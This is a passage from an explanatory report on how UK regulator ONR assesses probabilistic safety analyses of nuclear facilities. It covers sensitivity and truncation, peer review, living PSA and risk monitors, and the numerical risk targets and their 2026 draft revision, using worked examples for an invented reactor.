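The result varies by a factor of four, and whether this matters depends on the decision. Many countries, though not Britain, apply a core damage frequency target of 10⁻⁵ a year. If loss of off-site power were the only way to damage the fuel, the invented reactor would meet this target at a share of 5% but miss it above about 8.3%. The conclusion that shared failures deserve attention is more robust, because they account for about a third of the risk even at a share of 1%, and for 86% at 10%.

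Varying one assumption at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors. If the backup's failure probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the frequency would double to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. With a 10% share of common cause failures as well, it would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. ONR therefore expects dutyholders to test combinations of key assumptions too.

Sensitivity studies can also find cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes the consequences much worse. Suppose a flood's best-estimate height is 4.8 metres and the wall protecting the diesels is 5 metres high. A model using the best estimate shows no damage, but a flood 30 centimetres higher would pour over the wall and could disable everything behind it. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) warns that best-estimate analysis can miss such effects and calls for sensitivity studies to address them.

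A sensitivity study does not show how likely the alternative assumption is. An analyst can make a plant look safe by testing only mild changes, or dangerous by testing implausible ones, so inspectors have to judge whether the range of changes tested is wide enough to give confidence in the conclusions.

### Truncation

A large model can generate more cutsets than a computer can handle in a reasonable time, so analysts set a truncation limit and the software discards every cutset with a frequency below it. Each discarded cutset is negligible, but there may be enough of them to matter. For example, a limit of 10⁻¹¹ a year would remove 100,000 cutsets with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹² a year each, which add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

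ONR expects the dutyholder to state the cut-off and show that it is low enough for the total to converge. Analysts can show this by lowering the cut-off in steps. If a tenfold reduction raises the core damage frequency from 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, they need to lower the cut-off further. If the next step raises the frequency only to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, the total is close to converging.

A cut-off that is low enough for calculating the total risk may still be too high for other uses. Suppose a cutset has a frequency of 10⁻¹³ a year and includes the failure of a pump with probability 10⁻⁴. If staff take that pump out of service, its failure probability becomes 1 and the cutset's frequency rises to 10⁻⁹ a year. If the cut-off had excluded this cutset, an analyst who recalculated the risk from a saved list of cutsets without rerunning the model would miss it.

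Software often treats the success of a safety system as certain, another numerical shortcut that can distort Level 2 models. This makes little difference when failure is rare, but if containment fails in 60% of accidents, counting the success branch as 100% makes the release frequencies add up to 1.6 times the core damage frequency. ONR expects analysts to add up all the release categories, including those with little or no release, compare the total with the core damage frequency and explain any significant difference.

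### Recording assumptions and omissions

Designers of a new reactor have to make assumptions about things nobody has decided yet, such as how many people will work in the control room. ONR expects a table that lists and justifies each assumption and identifies the parts of the model or data that depend on it. The dutyholder also needs a process for reviewing these assumptions as real information becomes available, and should not assume anything it could find out.

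A forgotten assumption can invalidate a result without anyone noticing. If the analysts assume that a standby pump is tested every month, and the operator later switches to testing it every three months, the average probability of a hidden fault roughly triples. The table of assumptions should show the operator that the maintenance schedule affects the PSA.

Where it can, the dutyholder should estimate how much omissions from the model affect the calculated risk. Some omissions make a plant look less safe than it is. ONR notes that many PSAs leave out repairs because it is hard to predict how long they would take after an accident, which makes most models somewhat pessimistic. A dutyholder cannot assume that this pessimism cancels out the risk from a missing hazard, since the two may differ greatly in size.

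### When the conclusion changes

If a conclusion changes when an input varies within its plausible range, the inspector looks at how the dutyholder has dealt with that uncertainty. For a decision that relies on PSA, ONR accepts any of three responses: minimising the most important uncertainties, showing that they do not affect the result, or allowing for them by applying the precautionary principle. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to put off protective measures.

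The dutyholder could look for better data on shared failures of the diesels, or examine whether its own machines have the same weaknesses as those in the database. But diesels rarely fail together, so the evidence might never be good enough to distinguish a 5% share of common cause failures from a 10% share. The dutyholder could instead change the plant. If a better backup failed with probability 0.05, the fuel damage frequency would be 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year even with a 10% share, and the reactor would meet the 10⁻⁵ target across the whole range. The dutyholder would still have to consider whether the improvement was reasonably practicable.

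ONR expects dutyholders, as far as is reasonably practicable, to consider research where a model is uncertain or incomplete, and better data where the inputs are uncertain. Where knowledge of the risk is very uncertain, the 2014 SAPs allow ONR to concentrate mainly on the hazard, meaning the harm the material could do, and less on the estimated chance of an accident.

ONR treats its numerical targets as approximate guidelines and takes a pessimistic view of the estimate when a plant only just meets one. Under the SAPs, inspectors should not be drawn into arguments if a dutyholder refines a calculation until it just meets a target, because moving an estimate across the target does not make an unsafe plant safe. Revising the invented reactor's frequency from 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ would therefore make very little difference to ONR's judgement.

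### Comparing predictions with past accidents

Critics of PSA argue that reactors have suffered far more accidents than the models predict. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a statistical study of nuclear accidents, says that PSA predicts events poorly and tends to underrate incidents that cascade into failures. The campaign group WISE makes a similar case in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. It cites the physicist M. V. Ramana, who considers vendors' figures misleading, including Areva's estimate that an EPR would have one core damage accident in 1.6 million years.

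By one count, the world's reactors had eight core damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in every 1,900. If accidents were independent and every reactor had the same core damage frequency, the chance of seeing at least eight would be:

| Core damage frequency per year | Expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 | 48% |
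| 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

The count depends on what qualifies as core damage and on whether the reactors damaged at Fukushima count as one accident or several. But even four accidents would have a chance of only about 1 in 50,000 if the frequency were 10⁻⁵, so the average reactor of the past was clearly not that safe.

This does not show that a PSA of a particular modern reactor is wrong. The usual reply is that the accidents happened at reactors of other designs, and that designers, operators and regulators have since learned from them. The Chernobyl reactor, for instance, had a very different design from an EPR. The figures also cover different hazards, because the UK EPR's estimated frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year excludes earthquakes, while the historical record includes Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident.

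The reply is reasonable up to a point, but the gap is very large, with the UK EPR figure about 750 times lower than the historical average. Some of the difference must come from better design, such as more independent safety systems. However, correcting the causes of past accidents does not show that analysts have found the causes of future ones. Learning from past accidents is therefore a better answer to the criticism of old designs than to the criticism that PSAs are incomplete.

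Near misses, which analysts call precursors, provide more evidence than accidents because there are more of them. For each precursor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, then add up the probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 1982 on the core damage risk from 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, including the accident at Three Mile Island.

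Suppose a fleet of the invented reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years. For that period, the PSA predicts 50 losses of off-site power and 0.07 cases in which both diesels then fail. Suppose two such cases actually occurred, and the backup prevented fuel damage both times. Each case still had a 0.1 probability of ending in fuel damage, so together they suggest a fuel damage frequency of 0.2/1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This is almost 30 times the PSA's figure and a strong sign that the analysts have underestimated common cause failure.

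Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used precursors to estimate core damage frequency, mainly at Western second-generation plants. They consider PSA a well-developed framework but see defects in how it quantifies overall risk, and recommend complementing it with statistical experience. The two approaches are not fully independent. In the example above, the 0.1 for the backup comes from the PSA, so an error in that number would also make the precursor estimate wrong.

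Operating experience cannot replace the model either. By the formula used earlier for software tests, it would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that a design's core damage frequency is no higher than 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. A fleet of 400 identical reactors would need more than 10,000 years. After Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), on the staff of the US regulator, answered questions about why PRA is still needed when there is experience of real accidents. They describe PRA as an important tool for supporting decisions.

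A small chance that the analysis is incomplete can add more to the estimated accident frequency than all the faults in the model. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something serious enough to make the true frequency 10⁻⁴ a year, the weighted average is 0.99 × 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. This is more than twice the calculated frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷. ONR acknowledges that there is usually little historical experience of rare, severe accidents and that their risk is very difficult to quantify precisely. It therefore expects a safety case to rest on several independent and diverse arguments, so that an error in the PSA would not undermine the whole case.

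## Quality assurance, peer review and keeping the model up to date

An analyst producing a PSA can misplace a decimal point, work from an old drawing or use a computer code outside the conditions it was designed for. Others can find such mistakes only if they can see how the analysts reached each number. Licence condition 17 requires quality assurance for everything that affects safety, and ONR expects dutyholders to apply it at every stage of producing and using a PSA.

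### Making the analysis checkable

ONR expects the dutyholder to have a written procedure for each task, such as identifying initiating events or estimating human error. Inspectors may audit these procedures before they examine the model in detail, since a flawed procedure can affect every result that depends on it. They may also ask the dutyholder to assess its own PSA against ONR's guide.

Designers often keep changing a plant while analysts are modelling it, so the dutyholder has to state a freeze date. All the models, data and documents in a submission should match the plant's design and operation on that date. Suppose the designers of the invented reactor decide after that date to supply both diesels from one fuel tank, and the probability that contaminated fuel stops both is 0.0005. The fuel damage frequency would rise from 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The PSA would still be correct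 for the old design, but an inspector who knew the freeze date could ask what had changed since.

Many inputs come from other computer codes, which calculate, for example, how hot the fuel gets after a pipe breaks. The dutyholder should check that these codes work correctly and represent reality well enough, and should use them only within their limits. A code tested only on fast, pumped flows might be unreliable for slow natural convection. Analysts also must divide the plant into blocks for the calculation, and blocks that are too large can hide a local hot spot. ONR expects inspectors to be able to audit both this division and the input files.

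Principle AV.5 of the SAPs calls for documentation that lets others review the models and data. A reader should be able to trace each part of the PSA to information about the plant or, where there is none, to a recorded assumption. The dutyholder should also verify the results of computer programs and have someone independent check any hand calculations.

The analysts need suitable qualifications and experience. ONR's 2026 draft of the SAPs adds that if a dutyholder uses artificial intelligence (AI) to generate part of a safety case, the owner of the case should oversee the work closely enough to be sure that the output suits its purpose. The safety case should also identify where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. This could help reviewers decide what to look for. For example, an AI tool that drafted fault trees from drawings might omit the same cooling supply from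 every tree, an error that human analysts working separately would be less likely to repeat.

### How peer review works

ONR refers inspectors to American standards for an example of what an independent peer review should involve. The main one for existing types of reactor is the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. A large early release is one that happens too quickly for people nearby to shelter or evacuate.

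A companion standard covers reactors not cooled by ordinary water. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) explains how peer review works under that standard. The US regulator issued the guide for trial use and reissued it with minimal changes in August 2026, according to a notice reprinted by Daeryun Law (2026), a law firm.

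The reviewers prepare, study the documents off site, meet on site to agree their conclusions, and write a report. They compare the model with the plant's design and procedures, and walk around the plant if it has been built. They examine the assumptions and check whether the results are consistent with the structure of the model and with PRAs of similar plants.

Nobody may review work they carried out or supervised, and reviewers need experience of the methods they are judging. The NRC accepts that it can be hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and expert enough. For unusual designs, it agrees that the developer's staff should support the reviewers, who would otherwise struggle to understand the reactor.

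The standards contain high-level requirements, each with a set of more detailed supporting requirements. Reviewers judge how well the PRA meets each supporting requirement, using two capability categories:

| Category | What the analysis can do |
|---|---|
| I | Identify the most important accident sequences in terms of functions or systems |
| II | Give a realistic assessment of risk, in line with current good practice |

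In a Category I analysis, for example, the failure data might come mainly from general databases, while a Category II analysis would make more use of the plant's own records. In *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the equivalent guide for water-cooled reactors, NRC expects Category II to be good enough for most uses of a PRA, and that Category I may be enough for some requirements. ASME/ANS removed a third, more demanding category in 2022, reasoning that Category II already calls for refined analysis of whatever matters most to the risk and that a standard for minimum requirements need not go further.

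A single requirement, such as defining component boundaries, may apply to hundreds of components. The reviewers can still treat it as met if the analysts defined most of the boundaries but overlooked a few, but not if they defined none. Either way, the analysts have to correct the omissions or show that they are irrelevant to the decision.

The reviewers record their observations under four headings:

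| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Finding | A problem that the owner must address for the PRA, or the process for updating it, to be adequate |
| Suggestion | A desirable improvement |
| Best practice | Something other companies would want to copy |
| Unreviewed analysis method | A method that is new or beyond the team's expected expertise |

Someone then has to make sure that the owner deals with the findings. In an October 2014 summary, an NRC working group noted that there was no explicit guidance on how to close them (NRC, 2014). NRC staff drafted a process in the 2016 financial year, and under the 2022 guide, the records of a PRA should include independent assessments of how the owner resolved the findings. In a presentation on earlier applications, NRC staff said that they generally have to ask for more information if the record of a finding does not show that the PRA meets the requirement.

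A PRA needs a new review when its owner upgrades it, although the review may cover as little as one supporting requirement. A newly developed method needs one review of the method itself and another of how the analysts applied it.

In the United States, a good peer review reduces the need for NRC staff to examine the PRA in depth. In the UK, ONR inspectors may ask for a review's scope and findings, and for the dutyholder's plan and progress in addressing those findings, to help them plan their own assessment. If the reviewers had found serious problems in the fire model, for example, an inspector might spend more time on that model and check whether the dutyholder had fixed the problems.

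### Re-running the model

ONR expects the dutyholder to provide all the computer files for the PSA model and its reliability data. ONR also needs a licence for the software or some other way to run the model, so inspectors do not have to rely on a printed report.

Suppose an analyst enters the probability of a shared diesel failure in the invented reactor's model as 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The model gives a fuel damage frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about a third of the correct figure, and the report contains nothing obviously wrong. An inspector with the model can compare its inputs with the source data, correct the error and rerun the model. The inspector can also test assumptions the dutyholder chose not to vary.

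Re-running a model does not reveal errors in the calculations behind it. If a calculation wrongly shows that one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the model will give the same wrong answer every time. This is one reason inspectors sometimes repeat the supporting calculations. They can also visit an existing plant to confirm some of the assumptions, or hold a detailed workshop on how a plant that has not yet been built would respond to faults.

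ONR sometimes pays contractors to do this work. Its inspectors can choose which parts of the guide's long checklist to apply, but they may give contractors less freedom.

### What peer review can miss

Two teams can follow the same standard and still get very different answers. The NRC acknowledges that analysts may make different assumptions and approximations and still meet the requirements. Suppose two teams analyse the invented reactor, and the evidence is too weak to show which of them has chosen the better inputs:

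| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each diesel's failures that stop both | 1% | 10% |
| Probability that the backup fails | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Fuel damage frequency per year | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Team B's result is nearly 16 times as high as Team A's. A peer reviewer who saw only one of these analyses might reasonably accept it.

A benchmark exercise can measure such differences by giving several teams the same plant or system to analyse independently. Close agreement would not prove that the teams were right, because they might all have made the same mistake.

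Peer review has the same weakness when analysts across the profession share an assumption. When they routinely left out failures of natural convection, for example, a reviewer comparing one model with those for similar plants would have found nothing unusual. The NRC expects sensitivity studies of assumptions that could affect a decision, but says that further studies are unlikely to be necessary if an assumption follows a consensus method. Widely shared assumptions may therefore be tested less than others.

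A PRA that follows good practice can still be inadequate for a particular decision. The NRC gives the example of pipe failures, which analysts do not normally include in the basic model. A PRA without them could meet the standard but would be unsuitable for deciding how often to inspect the pipes.

The quality of a review also depends on who carries it out. American guidance has clear rules on reviewers' qualifications, but an NRC working group reported that questions about those qualifications had still occasionally arisen after reviews were complete.

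### Living PSA

Even a correct model becomes outdated as the plant changes. Under FA.11, ONR expects a living PSA, which the dutyholder keeps consistent with the current design and operation. The reasons for an update include:

- a change to the equipment, operating limits, or maintenance and testing schedules
- new operating experience from the plant or elsewhere
- a better understanding of how accidents develop
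- improved modelling methods

Principle AV.7 calls for dutyholders to collect data throughout a plant's life. They need records of equipment failures and of how long equipment is out of service, and a database of events that disrupted normal operation or could have done so. For each event, the database should include any testing or maintenance under way at the time that could be related.

Combining all the data from a plant's life can hide the effects of ageing, which ONR asks inspectors to consider. Suppose a group of pumps failed twice in its first 500 demands and eight times in the next 500. The overall failure probability is 0.01, but it is 0.016 for the second 500 demands. Analysts would have to decide whether the difference was due to chance or the pumps were wearing out.

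The dutyholder updates the PSA at the ten-yearly safety reviews that licence condition 15 requires. Interim reviews depend on how many changes the dutyholder has made and how important they are. US rules require companies with a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, to upgrade the PRA every four years.

A dutyholder might not update the model after every small change, but the NRC expects it to consider the combined effect of changes not yet included. ONR expects licensees with living PSA programmes to keep the relevant files and records for the life of the facility.

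### Risk monitors

A normal PSA gives the average risk over a year. A risk monitor uses the same kind of model to calculate the risk at a particular moment, given the reactor's operating mode and the equipment that is out of service. ONR notes that the monitor leaves out the usual adjustment for the fraction of the year spent in each mode. If a reactor runs at power for 90% of the year and its faults at power contribute 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the annual frequency, the monitor would show 10⁻⁵ a year while the reactor was at power.

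For the invented reactor, a monitor would give these results:

| Equipment out of service | Fuel damage frequency per year | Probability of fuel damage in a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Backup | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One diesel | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One diesel and the backup | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

If each machine needs a week of maintenance, doing the work in separate weeks gives a total fuel damage probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ over the fortnight. Doing both jobs in the same week gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, six times as much. A monitor can also account for the weather. If a storm made loss of off-site power ten times as likely, every figure in the table would rise tenfold, and staff might postpone the maintenance.

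Heysham 2, Torness and Sizewell B use their risk monitors every day. According to ONR, control room staff use them to manage the risk from the plant's current configuration, and planners use them to avoid unnecessary peaks in risk over the short, medium and long term. The stations also report the current risk level to staff across the site, for example in daily briefings. The display can also show the state of the deterministic layers of protection, which staff should consider alongside the calculated risk.

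Because of the gap in the AGR models, staff at Heysham 2 and Torness can use their monitor, ESOP, only at power and during some stages of start-up and shutdown. Staff at Sizewell B can also use theirs, RiskWatcher, to plan outages.

Risk calculations can also help operators decide how long a station may run with equipment out of service. If the operators of the invented reactor allowed each repair to add no more than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of fuel damage, they could run it without one diesel for about four days, or without the backup for about six.

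ONR tells inspectors to check whether the underlying PSA adequately represents the reactor's operating mode and whether the monitor includes all the necessary configurations, such as connections between systems. When a component is not in the model, staff have to select another to represent it. If the model omits a valve, for example, they might mark the pump it serves as unavailable. Station procedures should make clear when staff can use the monitor and how they should respond to the result.

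Inspectors also ask how the station chose its risk thresholds. While one of the invented reactor's diesels is out of service, the fuel damage frequency is nearly fifteen times as high, but a one-week outage adds only about a quarter to the risk for the year. A threshold that is reasonable for a short repair could therefore be much too high for a condition that lasts all year.

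## The risk levels against which results are compared

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge whether the calculated risk from a whole plant is high or low by comparing it with numerical targets in the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). Each target has an upper value, the Basic Safety Level (BSL), and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective (BSO). The 2014 edition of the SAPs has nine targets. Targets 1 to 3 cover doses in normal operation, Target 4 covers design basis faults, and Target 9 covers accidents that could kill 100 or more people. Targets 5 to 8, the main subject here, cover the risk to individuals from accidents.

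### Above, between and below the levels

ONR expects new facilities to meet the BSLs, but an older one may exceed a BSL because its designers worked to earlier standards or its equipment has deteriorated. Inspectors then assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable, and press the dutyholder to search systematically for options, including through research. ONR accepts continued operation only if no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term. It also wants a clear plan for reducing the risk later. Inspectors consider whether to restrict the activity or shut the facility down.

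Between the two levels, the dutyholder has to show that the risk is ALARP, and the higher the risk, the stronger the argument has to be. Inspectors also examine the PSA's assumptions and uncertainties more closely when the result is close to the BSL.

When a risk is below the BSO, inspectors can just check the dutyholder's arguments. ONR set the BSOs at levels where it thinks further scrutiny would be a poor use of its resources, but the dutyholder's legal duty still applies below them.

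### Targets 5 to 8

Two of the targets limit a person's risk of death, and the other two limit how often accidents cause doses of a given size:

| Target | Person at risk | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | On the site | Risk of death per year | All accidents at the site |
| 6 | On the site | Frequency in each dose band | Any single accident |
| 7 | Off the site | Risk of death per year | All accidents at the site |
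| 8 | Off the site | Total frequency in each dose band | All accidents at one facility |

Targets 5 and 7 have the same values, a BSL of 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000) and a BSO of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). Targets 6 and 8 use different dose bands but the same series of frequencies:

| Dose on the site (Target 6) | Dose off the site (Target 8) | BSL per year | BSO per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0.1–1 mSv | 1 | 10⁻² |
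| 2–20 mSv | 1–10 mSv | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| 20–200 mSv | 10–100 mSv | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 200–2,000 mSv | 100–1,000 mSv | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 2,000 mSv | Above 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The levels form a staircase on a graph, with lower frequencies for larger doses. ONR's specialist PSA guide has the Target 8 column headings the wrong way round, with the stricter values under "BSL". The headings are correct in the SAPs and in ONR's guide on the use of PSA.

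The off-site bands roughly correspond to the measures authorities would take to protect people around the site. After an accident in the lowest band, they might advise people not to eat some food produced nearby. At 10 to 100 mSv, they would probably restrict food many kilometres away and tell people near the site to shelter or take iodine tablets. At 100 to 1,000 mSv, they would probably evacuate the surrounding population.

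To place an accident in a Target 8 band, analysts calculate the dose to a hypothetical person at the nearest inhabited place or one kilometre away, whichever is closer. If the dose is greatest further out, they calculate it there instead. They assume the person stays directly downwind throughout the release. For Target 7, they can account for how often the wind blows in each direction.

### Where the numbers come from

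The risk levels start from a policy of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator. HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a risk of 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both.

Workers also face a risk from normal operation. At the legal limit of 20 mSv a year, and with a 4% chance of death per sievert (1,000 mSv), that risk is 0.02 × 0.04, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for accidents before the total reaches one in 1,000. ONR halved this to 10⁻⁴ because accident risks to workers are difficult to estimate. For the public, ONR used HSE's figure of one in 10,000 directly, since few people off the site receive anything near the legal dose limit. The two BSLs are therefore equal, which ONR describes as a coincidence.

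Target 6 makes no allowance for the time people spend away from the danger. Suppose an accident happens once in 50 years and gives 100 mSv to anyone in a room that is occupied 1% of the time. The risk of death is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is below the Target 5 BSO. But the accident's frequency of 0.02 a year is twice the Target 6 BSL for that dose. The dutyholder therefore has a reason to prevent the accident rather than just rely on the room being empty.

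ONR originally meant Target 6 to apply to all the accidents at a facility added together. It changed this after realising that the target would then be almost ten times as demanding as its other guidance.

The Target 8 staircase dates from the 1992 SAPs. ONR checks it against individual risk by imagining a facility that just meets every BSL. For the public, it assumes a 5% chance of death per sievert. If every accident gives the highest dose in its band, each of the four lower bands contributes the same risk. For the 100 to 1,000 mSv band, this is:

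10⁻³ × 1 Sv × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

ONR assumes that doses above 1,000 mSv are always fatal, so the top band adds 10⁻⁴, and the total risk is 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Allowing for changes in wind and weather reduces this to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for someone living just outside the site, though ONR gives about 10⁻⁵ elsewhere in the same document. Both figures are well below the Target 7 BSL of 10⁻⁴, which leaves room for the risk from other facilities on the site.

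### A worked comparison

Suppose a reactor's PSA has separate models for internal faults, fires and earthquakes, and gives these frequencies for accidents causing off-site doses of 100 to 1,000 mSv:

| Cause | Frequency per year | Share of the BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 40% |
| Fires | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% |
| Earthquakes | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| Total | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120% |

If the dutyholder plotted the three results as separate points on the staircase, each would be below the BSO of 10⁻⁵. Target 8 applies to their total, which is above the BSO but only 1.2% of the BSL. ONR tells inspectors to watch for separate points in the same band and combine them.

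Adding the results can also mislead if one model is more pessimistic than the others. If a realistic frequency for the earthquakes were 2 × 10⁻⁶, the total would be 9 × 10⁻⁶, just below the BSO. ONR treats the levels as approximate, so being just below the BSO instead of above it should make little difference to an inspector, who would learn more by asking what could reduce the earthquake risk.

Errors in the dose can matter more. If the earthquakes caused doses of 1,100 mSv instead of 900 mSv, they would move into the top band, where the BSO is 10⁻⁶, and exceed that BSO by a factor of five. Dose estimates can be uncertain by far more than this. For radioactive iodine released after a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor, ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) gives illustrative uncertainties of a factor of 5 to 50 in the amount released and a factor of 10 in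 how the plume disperses. Each band from 0.1 to 1,000 mSv spans only a factor of 10. ONR therefore expects inspectors to take more account of uncertainty when a result is just outside a band, and warns against relying heavily on absolute risk estimates that lack empirical support.

The levels also assume a full-scope PSA. If the analysts had left out earthquakes, the total of 7 × 10⁻⁶ would appear to meet the BSO. When a PSA covers less, inspectors need to adjust the levels or hold off on the comparison. In the second step of its assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, ONR decided the PSA's scope was too limited for a direct comparison with Targets 7, 8 and 9.

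Annual averages can hide short periods of high risk. With one diesel and the backup out of service, the invented reactor has a fuel damage frequency of 10⁻³ a year. If one in ten of these accidents gave someone off the site a dose above 1,000 mSv, the frequency of such doses would be 10⁻⁴ a year, equal to the BSL. But a week in this condition would contribute only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to the annual figure. Under the 2014 SAPs, dutyholders should avoid any short-term risk that would exceed a BSL if it continued, except in special circumstances that they justify in advance.

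### What counts as one facility

ONR defines a facility as a part of a site identified as a separate unit for the purposes of nuclear or radiological risk. It could be a single reactor, a group of fuel processing plants, or a dock containing a naval reactor, together with the dock's support systems. The definition leaves some choice over what counts as one facility, which can affect the comparison with Target 8.

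Suppose a group of processing plants has a total frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year in the 100 to 1,000 mSv band. As one facility, the group is at three times the BSO. If the dutyholder counts it as six facilities with equal risks, each has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year and falls below the BSO, even though the risk to people living nearby is unchanged.

Target 7 should prevent this, because it covers the whole site however the dutyholder divides it. ONR estimates that five to ten facilities that each just met the Target 8 BSLs would together reach the Target 7 BSL if they all affected the same person. However, a full comparison with Target 7 needs a Level 3 PSA, which many existing sites do not have. Their operators often present Target 8 results instead, so inspectors have to check the boundaries themselves.

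### Core damage and large release targets

Many other countries use a core damage frequency target of 10⁻⁵ a year, and a typical target for large releases is 10⁻⁶ a year. ONR has no equivalent of either target. It uses radiation doses instead, which it acknowledges is relatively uncommon.

A core damage target does not cover what happens after the fuel fails. Suppose two reactors each have a core damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but containment fails in 1% of core damage accidents at the first and 50% at the second. Both meet the core damage target. If every containment failure gave someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv, the frequencies of such doses would be 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and only the first reactor would be below the Target 8 BSO.

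A large release target would distinguish between these reactors, but it does not count smaller releases or show how much harm a release would do. Dose-based levels cover both, but they require analysts to predict the release, the weather and people's exposure, which adds the uncertainties described above. Core damage frequency is easier to calculate and to compare between designs, so ONR still finds it useful.

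Vendors from abroad often present core damage and large release frequencies, which need further analysis or interpretation before inspectors can compare them with ONR's targets. Some dutyholders simplify the comparison with Target 5 by assuming that core damage always kills the person on the site. On this assumption, the UK EPR's estimated core damage frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which excludes earthquakes, would meet the BSO of 10⁻⁶. Two such reactors on one site would slightly exceed it, at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

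### From targets to risk indicators

The 2014 SAPs say that operators should not generally use basic safety objectives (BSOs) as design targets, but regulators have encouraged this elsewhere. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the UK EPR safety report, cites HSE guidance that meeting the BSOs can be an important part of the ALARP case for a new reactor. ONR writes in its 2024 radiological guide that modern facilities should aim for the BSO when deciding which faults need design basis analysis.

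The 2026 draft of the SAPs replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and the BSO with a regulatory focus level (RFL). ONR states in the draft that RFLs "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". Dutyholders should have their own measures of risk, which may differ from ONR's. The draft also merges Targets 5 and 7 into Risk Indicator 5, for people on or off the site.

ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that the new terms clarify where it should direct its attention. It merged the two targets because they were closely related and one indicator would be simpler. ONR has raised several of the lower levels for normal operation and design basis faults by a factor of five or ten. For example, the level for annual dose to a member of the public in normal operation rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. The accident risk values in Targets 5 to 8 stay the same.

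For PSA results, the draft mainly changes the wording, but it also makes an important change to what inspectors do below the lower level. Under the 2014 edition, they "need not" seek improvements there, so an inspector who noticed a cheap and effective one could still raise it. Under the draft, they "should not" seek improvements, although the dutyholder's legal duty would remain.

This would make the adequacy of the PSA more important. In the worked comparison, reducing the earthquake estimate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take the total below the RFL and end the search for improvements in that dose band. The draft applies the policy only if the risk estimate is credible, so inspectors would still have to examine the analysis before deciding not to seek further improvements.

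Inspectors may also see fewer calculations made specifically for ONR, because under the draft they should consider the dutyholder's own measures, such as core damage frequency, to avoid additional analysis where possible. This could save vendors work, but core damage frequency would not reveal a weak containment like the one in the example above.

ONR asked in the consultation whether the new framework was suitable and the RFLs were clearly explained. It promised to publish a response after the consultation closed, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. It is therefore too early to say whether dutyholders or campaigners object to the change.

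The framework may change again for political reasons. The UK Government has promised to cut back regulatory guidance that goes beyond enforcing legal duties. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) also announced that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the policy on tolerable risk. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a commentary by barristers, raises the possibility of tension between the government and ONR over how far to take proportionality. ONR intends to update its risk framework after it receives the panel's findings.

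## Accidents that could kill a hundred people or more

Target 9 covers accidents that would kill at least 100 people, soon afterwards or through cancers that develop years later. It is a measure of societal risk, which ONR defines as the risk that a single event at one major industrial activity will kill a specified number of people. Targets 5 to 8 deal with the risk to an individual, so they do not show how many people a single accident could harm.

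### Why individual risk is not enough

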